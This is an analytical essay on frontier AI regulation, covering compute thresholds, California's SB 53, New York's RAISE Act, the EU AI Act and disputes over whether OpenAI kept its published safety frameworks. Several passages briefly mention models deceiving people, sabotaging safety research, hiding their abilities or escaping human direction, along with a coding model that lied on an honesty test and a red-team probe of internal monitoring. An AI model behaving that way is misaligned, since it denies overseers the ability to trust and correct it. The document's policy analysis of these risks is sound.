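# Regulating AI developers through rules on permitted activities: what such rules can and cannot reach

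## What an AI developer does, and what a rule can attach to

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law that governs frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Legislators have so far left these companies in private hands and written rules about what they may do, although a state worried about the models could in principle take over the work itself. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed with its RAISE Act that December, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes as they stood in June 2026. It finds broad agreement that developers should assess the risks of their models, reduce them, and publish a safety framework, a written account of how they do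 both. The nine texts agree much less on which companies, models and harms the duties should cover.

We can see why that is hard to settle by following one model through its life and asking at each stage who outside the company could tell what was going on.

### From first experiments to updates

Work on a model starts with research, in which staff test ideas on small models while others collect and clean the training data. CSIS mentions hundreds of experiments before the final training run of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Almost nobody outside the company can observe this stage. Companies usually say little about their data, for commercial reasons that are often legitimate, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large survey of the science, notes that silence can also conceal the use of unlicensed material. Choices made at this stage affect safety.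 For example, filtering the data can keep some dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological threats, out of a model altogether.

The large training run, or pre-training, comes next. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A project of that size is physically hard to hide. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases a scheme of oversight on this fact and estimates that governments would need to watch only five to ten companies. But the outside of a data centre doesn't show what it is computing. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company at least knows the customer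 and the size of the job, and *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews proposals to make such providers keep records and verify what their customers report. If the developer owns its chips, no cloud company has this information. Belfield wrote in 2024 that, until recently, governments learned of a new model when the company announced it, or earlier if the company chose to tell them.

Pre-training yields a base model, which developers refine in post-training. They train it further on specialised data, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Post-training needs less computation than pre-training but more human labour. It was once a fairly minor final step, but in 2025 a growing share of the improvement in leading models came from it and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Most outsiders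 involved in post-training are contractors who label data or rate answers, and they see only small parts of the work.

Testing runs alongside this work, and outsiders take part by invitation. By mid-2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to examine models before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a staff member of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This suggests that outsiders can find flaws when they have access, but Anthropic had to grant that access.

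By this time the developer is often using the model for its own work. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff widely used the Mythos model during the later stages of its development. Internal use can include writing the company's code, generating training data for later models and evaluating other models. Outsiders find this stage the hardest to observe. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use, unlike release, produces no signals that others can pick up, so regulators have no reliable way of their own to learn which internal systems exist or what they can do. Cloud companies can help less here than they can with training, where each run is one long job for an identifiable customer. A finished model answers a stream of small, often automated requests, and inspecting those raises privacy problems that counting chips does not.

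Release makes the model available to people outside the company. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and let customers send it requests. Others publish the weights, after which anyone can keep a copy and the developer cannot withdraw it. Either way, the developer learns more about the model from public use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once remarked that a company has to put a model in front of a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do. Developers also retrain the model after release, connect it to databases and give it tools, and the whole system may become much more capable while the underlying model barely changes.

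A government that waits until it can see a model for itself therefore waits until release, which is too late for prevention if the weights are published.

### The early argument for binding rules

Before any of the laws above had passed, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued for intervening sooner. The paper had 24 authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim.

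Anderljung and colleagues base their argument on three difficulties. First, dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone intending or noticing them. As language models grew, particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, seemed to improve quite suddenly, though the paper acknowledges that researchers dispute how to interpret these jumps. Second, safeguards on a released model are unreliable because users keep finding ways around them. Third, models spread. When Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week. Someone could also steal a model before its release. Rules confined to the places where people use AI, such as hospitals or police forces, would miss most of these problems, so Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation had to cover development, release and the period after release. It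 would need agreed safety standards, a way for regulators to see what developers were doing, and a way to secure compliance that did not rely only on the companies' good will.

The paper was more cautious than its reputation as an argument for licensing might suggest. It reserved licences for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and it warned that early rules could lock in practices that were still immature. It also said that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety, so the danger it described was a forecast. That forecast looked much better founded by April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself.

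### The five parts of a rule

Any rule of this kind has five parts: a trigger (the fact that brings someone under the rule), a covered activity, a duty, some proof of compliance, and a sanction. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the motorway speed limit to explain how rules work. The table sets the speed limit beside a rule the paper suggests for AI, that developers must evaluate a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The proof and the sanction in the right-hand column are plausible ways of completing that rule.

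| Part of the rule | Motorway speed limit | Evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The vehicle is on a motorway | The model is at the frontier |
| Covered activity | Driving | Releasing the model |
| Duty | Stay at or below 70 miles per hour | Test first for dangerous capabilities |
| Proof of compliance | A speed camera | The developer's records of its tests |
| Sanction | A fine | A fine, or withdrawal of the model |

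A speed camera works without the driver's help and measures exactly what the law limits. With AI, the evidence comes from the company being checked, and it shows that tests took place but does not show that the model is safe.

It is also hard to define what triggers a rule, because a developer may need to know whether the rule applies before the model exists. Schuett and colleagues point out that it makes little sense to impose duties before training on models defined by capabilities that emerge only during training. Legislators therefore use a measurable proxy for danger, most often the amount of computation used in training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four kinds of trigger: properties of the developer, such as its number of employees; the cost of building the model; properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws; and its impact,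 such as how many commercial users it has. A company can count its employees at any time, but it can count a model's users only after release.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes attaching rules to the company instead of the model. Its main evidence is that "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to heavy post-training, fell outside thresholds drafted before such models existed. If models one day learn continuously, there may be no finished model to apply a threshold to. This argument is persuasive about what should trigger regulation but less so about the duties that follow, because someone must still decide which of the company's models, and which uses of them, a duty covers.

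Charnock and colleagues define internal use by the task a system performs. They reject many writers' definition, which is use of a system available only inside the company, because it leaves out a model that customers can also buy, even when the developer uses the same model to work on its own training pipeline.

### How far the state can go

The mildest step a government can take is to ask AI developers for voluntary commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed such commitments on safety. An outside tracker cited by CSIS later graded how well companies had kept them, giving Anthropic a B– and the other leading companies a C or worse.

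A disclosure law requires a company to publish information but leaves most of the content to the company. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws. Mandatory standards go further, because the state also decides what the company must achieve. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. An audit requirement adds an outside check on the company. As of June 2026, Illinois had made third-party evaluation mandatory, while California and New York had removed similar clauses from their bills before signing them.

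All of these let the company act first and answer for it later. Under release approval, or licensing, the developer may not release the model until an authority agrees, much as a drug company may not sell a new medicine until it has been properly tested. Regulators can also require approval during development. Anderljung and colleagues point to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States even for test flights, and to laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens, which must register and accept inspections. Belfield imagines phasing in approval for training runs. Companies would at first only notify the government, later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually have to wait for permission.

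A legislature could go further than requiring approval and ban certain training methods, forbid models with certain capabilities, or cap the computation used to build a model. The US government already imposed a narrower ban in June 2026, when it issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The most extreme option is for the state to take ownership of the company or its core assets, which is no longer regulation in the ordinary sense.

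This ranking measures how much discretion the company loses, not safety. A ban that nobody can check may well achieve less than a disclosure duty backed by protection for employees who report violations.

### Precise rules and broad principles

A requirement of any strength can be exact or general. "Do not exceed 70 miles per hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. A developer can know in advance whether it has met a rule, and an inspector can check easily. But rules become outdated quickly, catch some harmless cases while missing harmful ones, and may lead companies to follow their wording while defeating their purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed emissions tests but polluted on the road. Principles last longer and let a legislature act before anyone knows the best method, but they cost more to enforce and leave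 companies unsure how to comply.

For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, and moving towards rules as good practice emerges. They favour specific rules from the start where the right conduct is already clear, such as which categories of information developers must report. They also recommend close oversight by regulators and third parties, and an urgent effort to build up regulators' expertise.

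They state seven assumptions. The risks are poorly understood and changing. Safety methods are immature, and the developers are best placed to improve them, but the developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. Regulators lack expertise and information, but they can judge a company's practices more easily than they can design detailed rules. The few companies concerned are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty. Anyone who doubts these assumptions has more reason to favour rules, which would be suitable if adequate safety measures already existed, if universities and others could improve them as well as companies can, or if legal certainty mattered most.

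Schuett and colleagues admit that divergent incentives are a problem for both principles and rules, since companies that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule. Much therefore depends on oversight. If a company decides what a principle means and no regulator can contradict it, the result is hard to distinguish from self-regulation. American nuclear law offers limited reassurance, because from the 1990s onwards it moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles. Its regulators also began with more relevant expertise than the industry had, whereas AI regulators begin with less.

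### Products without a design to inspect

Nobody can check an AI model the way an inspector checks a bridge, by calculating loads and comparing the structure with its design, because nobody wrote the model line by line. Engineers choose the data and write the training program, which then sets billions or trillions of weights. What the model learns is spread so widely across these weights that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. Interpretability techniques offer ways to look inside a model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that they require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead.

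This condition is called opacity, meaning that neither the developer nor the regulator can tell what a model will do by examining its internal workings. Opacity differs from secrecy. A court can order a company to open its files, but an inspector with every weight and every line of training code would still have nothing like the bridge's drawings. Products in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give a robust figure for how reliably a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. They can test the model, within limits, and regulators can examine how the company conducts itself. What can a law reasonably demand of a developer, and accept as proof, when no one can establish by inspection that the finished product is safe?

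## The training threshold: deciding who is covered by counting computation

Legislators cannot measure how dangerous an unfinished model will be, so most of them set a threshold for training compute, the total number of operations (additions and multiplications, abbreviated FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Developers may exceed the threshold, but the law then covers them.

### Where the numbers came from

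President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. In *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique of such thresholds, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the order's figures were meant to be temporary. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the 10^26 threshold had spread to the states.

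California's legislature first used the 10^26 line in SB 1047, a stricter bill of 2024 that also required the computation to have cost at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting among other things that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. The State of California's SB 53 (2025) kept the 10^26 line but replaced the cost test with a test of company size. Anyone who trains a model above the line is a "frontier developer". Most of the law's duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), records that an earlier draft set the revenue line at $100 million and also covered some models below the computation line. Legislators dropped both provisions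 to meet opponents' objections.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead adopts California's tests for operation count and revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, uses the same two tests.

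The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. A model that crosses it is presumed to have capabilities matching those of the most advanced models, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

Neither number was based on evidence of danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research had found models above 10^26 to be especially likely to cause catastrophes. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

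### Doing the sum

For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, with about two used to make the prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the weights.

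The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to several real but unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion weights and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Another has only 600 million weights, but its total is higher, at 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

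Now take an invented model near the frontier, with 400 billion weights (N = 4 × 10^11) and 40 trillion training tokens (D = 4 × 10^13):

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

A main training run of 9.6 × 10^25 operations is almost ten times the EU line and 4% short of the American one. If the developer then spends another 6 × 10^24 operations on post-training, the total rises to 1.02 × 10^26 and the model crosses the American line too, because all three state laws add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. Post-training is only about 6% of the total here. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in mid-2025 that industry observers put its usual share at 10 to 20%, so a developer whose main run ends this close to the line will probably cross it.

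The operation count also depends on the model's design. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the weights. If our model used 40 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token, the same training run would take 9.6 × 10^24 operations, and the model would start out just below even the EU line.

Developers can also calculate training computation from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. In one of the European Commission's examples, Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second run at half that speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, or 47 days on 50,000 chips. A cloud company or an inspector who knows how many chips ran and for how long can therefore roughly check a developer's figure without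 knowing anything about the model.

The check would be rough. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. If the developer of our model reports 9.6 × 10^25, the true figure could be between 6.7 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26. That whole range is far above the EU threshold, but it straddles California's. The definitions in the state laws don't specify a margin of error or a method of estimation.

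### What goes into the total

The laws also differ in how much they specify. The EU column below is based on the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which are not binding but show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

| Computation spent on | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
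| Generating synthetic training data that stays private | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Does not count | Not mentioned |

When a developer generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computation for all 100. The state laws leave such questions to whoever has to apply them. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count computation twice when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. Two states with identical wording could answer differently, so that the same model is covered in one and not in the other.

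Training thresholds may also miss firms that build on someone else's model. If a start-up downloads the weights of our model and does the final 6 × 10^24 operations of training itself, the model's total rises above 10^26. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so the start-up appears to be outside both laws. In the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a model takes on a developer's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For our model that would be about 3.2 × 10^25 operations, five times what the start-up used.

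One of the better features of these rules is that they can cover a company before its model exists. The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training computation before the main training run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. California's definition includes a company that has only started training, if it intends to use enough computation.

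### Why legislators chose computation

Helen Toner and Timothy Fist ran workshops on how to define frontier AI in the summer of 2023, when the idea was new. They saw several advantages in using computation. For a given type of model, more training compute goes with greater ability. Compute is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify. And because the largest training runs cost so much, a high threshold automatically exempts small firms. The Assembly committee similarly observed that the frontier models of any period are generally those that take the most computation to train.

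The AI Act's preamble adds that developers have to reserve their chips in advance, so they know roughly how much computation a model will take.

Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose computation triggers, but they make one of the best arguments for preferring them to triggers based on danger. If discovering a dangerous capability brought a company under regulation, the company would have a reason not to look for one. A developer has no such reason to avoid knowing its training compute, and could hardly avoid it anyway, since it pays for the chips.

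### How the count drifts away from the danger

A rule is misspecified when what it measures doesn't match what regulators care about. This can happen because the rule was badly designed from the start, because technology changed, or because companies adapted to the rule. The training threshold could be misspecified in all of these ways, and in some it already is.

Training is becoming more efficient. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. If a developer achieved the same reduction for a frontier model without changing its size, a training run of 10^26 operations would shrink to about 1.7 × 10^25. The model would be about as capable, but none of the three state laws would cover it.

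Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a more direct way round the threshold. A developer can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one with a fraction of the computation. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, covered models distilled from covered models, but the amended act has no such clause. A company that has trained a large model remains a frontier developer whatever else it builds, but it must publish release reports only for frontier models, and a small distilled model may not count as one. An outsider who distils another company's model may not be covered at all.

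None of these laws counts the computation spent when a model runs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which did better the longer it computed. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it is unknown whether o1 crossed 10^26, and unlikely that its smaller sibling o1-mini did. A Microsoft paper put o1-mini at about 100 billion weights, a disclosure that may have been accidental. By the formula above, a model of that size would need about 170 trillion tokens of training to reach the American threshold, more than four times as many as any of the Commission's examples. Yet o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. The EU's lower threshold might well have covered it, since a model of that size would reach it after 17 trillion tokens. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and the law would still count each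 one's training separately.

The threshold can also err by covering too many models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in 2026, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will be well behind the best models of their day. Toner and Fist note that people use "frontier model" to mean either a model at the current cutting edge or one above some level of risk. A fixed number of operations soon stops matching either meaning, because the cutting edge moves to larger training runs and better methods reduce the computation needed to reach any given level of danger.

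Companies might deliberately stay below the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to the rule requiring American banks to report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers will stop training just short of the threshold and release more error-prone models. Neither pair gives an example of a developer doing so, and at present it would make little sense. The state laws mostly require documents and reports, and New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, whereas a leading model costs hundreds of millions to develop. A duty to obtain permission before release would give companies a much stronger reason to limit the computation that counts toward the threshold.

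A legislature can reduce misspecification by letting someone correct the rule. The European Commission can change the EU threshold, add other indicators, and designate individual models. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but under the final version the Department of Technology only makes annual recommendations to the legislature, the first due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether companies can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. The Trump administration's executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for frontier models contains no fixed number and leaves the figure to the director of the National Security Agency. That makes the figure easy to revise, but companies cannot tell from the order whether they are covered.

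### Covering companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base coverage on the company. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. Ball, who also wrote the framework for private governance mentioned earlier, finished this paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

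Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole because its products can become dangerous overnight when something happens elsewhere in the bank. Similarly, an AI developer might fail to guard a valuable algorithm or to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, and neither failure is a property of any model. Or it might own a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with a good deal of such knowledge, and the danger would come from using them together.

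Supervising the company also makes it less important to define a "new" model, which is hard to do when developers constantly retrain, combine and modify existing ones. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major capability it had found in anything it was training, storing or releasing. This partly answers the objection that someone must still decide which models a duty covers, though someone would have to decide which capabilities count as major.

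A company might try to stay below $1 billion by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one in areas such as bankruptcy and banking law, and that the split would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

### A small firm with a dangerous model, a large firm with a harmless one

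Suppose a firm with $20 million in revenue and a research budget of $100 million distils a model using 5 × 10^24 operations, and the model turns out to be unusually good at helping people make pathogens. None of the three state laws would cover the firm, and it falls far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. The 2023 executive order would have covered the model only if the training data had been mainly biological sequences. California's SB 53 includes a legislative finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to the problem. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, they would still supervise the largest developers but would also want heavy investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

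A spending test works better for a company that spends heavily but has low sales. In California, a laboratory that raised $3 billion from investors, sold nothing, and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations for its own use would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would therefore escape most of the law, including the duty to publish a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it fully as soon as it planned to spend the money.

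A technology giant that spends $2 billion on research and trains a mediocre, harmless chatbot with 2 × 10^26 operations is the opposite case. All of these triggers cover it. Only the EU lets the company seek an exemption, and the terms are narrow. The company must produce evidence that its model is not among the most advanced, it cannot rely on safeguards it has added, and its obligations continue while the Commission decides. A spending test has no such exemption. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main purpose of regulation, for now, is to find out what the risks are, and learning that a large company's model is harmless is part of that.

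If the duty is to test and disclose, mistakenly covering the giant wastes some of its money and some of the regulator's time, whereas missing the small firm could lead to deaths. That is a reason to apply light duties to many developers and heavy duties to fewer. The state laws do this to some extent by requiring less of frontier developers with lower revenue, but they cover no developer below 10^26 operations.

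The EU could designate the small firm's model if it knew the model existed. The firm would not have to notify the Commission about a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations. It would normally have to keep technical documentation and provide it on request, but an official would first need a reason to ask.

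## California's SB 53: holding developers to their own published promises

SB 53 mostly requires companies that cross its computing threshold to keep promises they wrote themselves. California's legislators had earlier passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have imposed obligations on developers before they started training. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### The stricter bill of 2024

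SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse and build a way to shut it down completely, including by stopping the training run. The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol describing its tests and when it would use the shutdown. After training, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except training and evaluation. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

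The maximum fine rose with the cost of training the model. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, a court could fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30% for later violations. The Attorney General could also ask for a court order.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did many investors and several Democrats in Congress. They complained that it would hold a developer responsible for what other people did with its model, and that this would discourage companies from publishing weights. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it.

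Newsom's veto message focused on the bill's scope. Besides the point about small models, he wrote that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they produced the 2025 California report on frontier AI policy. But the law he signed that September, SB 53, has the same computation threshold and also ignores the setting. It mainly changed the duties, and dropped the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, ban on dangerous releases and compulsory audits.

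### How a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer must cover in its safety framework. They include the capability levels at which it would consider a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased weights. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the law does not set the levels or the safeguards.

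The developer then publishes the framework on its website. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law does not forbid changes that weaken the framework. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

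Developers must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, no later than its release. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the part outsiders played in them. Developers report incidents, and risks from internal use, to the state's Office of Emergency Services in separate, confidential filings. Because a developer can publish the report and release the model at the same time, officials have no opportunity to object before the release.

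The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement about its compliance, does not report an incident, or breaks its own published framework. A court may fine the developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

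This is still a change from the voluntary system. In August 2025, before the law existed, xAI published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Nothing further happened in 2025, but today the Attorney General could ask a court whether the framework contained any such exception.

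### The advantage of promising less

xAI was easy to catch because it had promised a number. Suppose it had written only that it would "take honesty into account" before each release. That sentence would tell the public much less, but xAI could hardly have broken it. SB 53 attaches the same maximum fine to both kinds of promise, so a company's lawyers have every reason to prefer the second.

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and campaigns for stricter rules, and she argues that Anthropic has already responded in this way. In its best-known safety document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to apply specified safeguards or pause if a model reached certain capabilities. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. By Gallagher's account, the new document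 defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed that policy's central promise to pause.

Anthropic had another reason besides legal risk to drop the promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because admitting they had them could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. A precise promise can therefore distort a company's testing as well as expose it to a fine.

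Some firm-sounding promises depend on the company's own judgement. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first replied that the existing ones applied, and later said that it had carried out additional evaluations and found the model safe to launch. An outsider who sees the higher score still can't easily show that the increase was "material" in the sense Google intended.

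Dean Ball, who has proposed regulating companies instead of models, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription is a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. That is a good argument against writing technical thresholds into a statute, but it doesn't require leaving the company as the sole judge of whether its framework is specific enough. SB 53 gives no official the power to send back a vague framework, but a state could grant a regulator that power and still keep the flexible approach.

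### Eight minutes of revenue

The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with leading developers' revenue. Anthropic reported $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. If keeping a promise delayed a release by one day and cost the company 1% of that day's revenue, the loss would exceed the maximum fine. A company with revenue of $500 million a year, which barely qualifies as large, would take in $1 million in about 17 hours.

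The total could be higher, because the law sets the maximum "per violation" but does not define how to count violations. A court might count a missing assessment as one violation per model, or as one per unassessed risk. Even a dozen maximum fines would equal only an hour and a half of Anthropic's revenue. A finding that a company had broken its promises might hurt it more, particularly with customers who rely on its safety claims, but someone would first have to bring a case.

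### The complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project made its first allegation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group argued this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had apparently not done so.

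OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxies. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not think they were ambiguous.

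The public evidence does not settle this dispute, which depends on a contested clause and on an ability that nobody can measure well. SB 53 protects OpenAI less than one might expect, because it excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith but has no such exception for a developer that breaks its own framework.

The September 2026 complaint is simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, its central commitment was to assess each new model for four risks and assign it a tier from one to three for each. The risks were cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which a model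 escapes human direction. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three safety reports gave a tier for any of the four risks.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific legal requirements. It had published evaluations of these models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra that framework's highest cybersecurity rating, "critical".

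This answer works fairly well for cyberattacks, since a reader of the report learns at least as much from "critical" as from a tier number. It is much weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. If OpenAI never assigned a tier for that risk, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assigned one privately, it may still have broken the law, because a release report must summarise the results of the catastrophic risk assessments that the framework requires. The missing tiers for manipulation matter less under this summary requirement, because California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation.

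OpenAI exposed itself to this complaint by making a promise that anyone could check. If it had published a framework like the one Gallagher attributes to Anthropic, whose tiers don't require any particular action, it would have risked less by assigning them.

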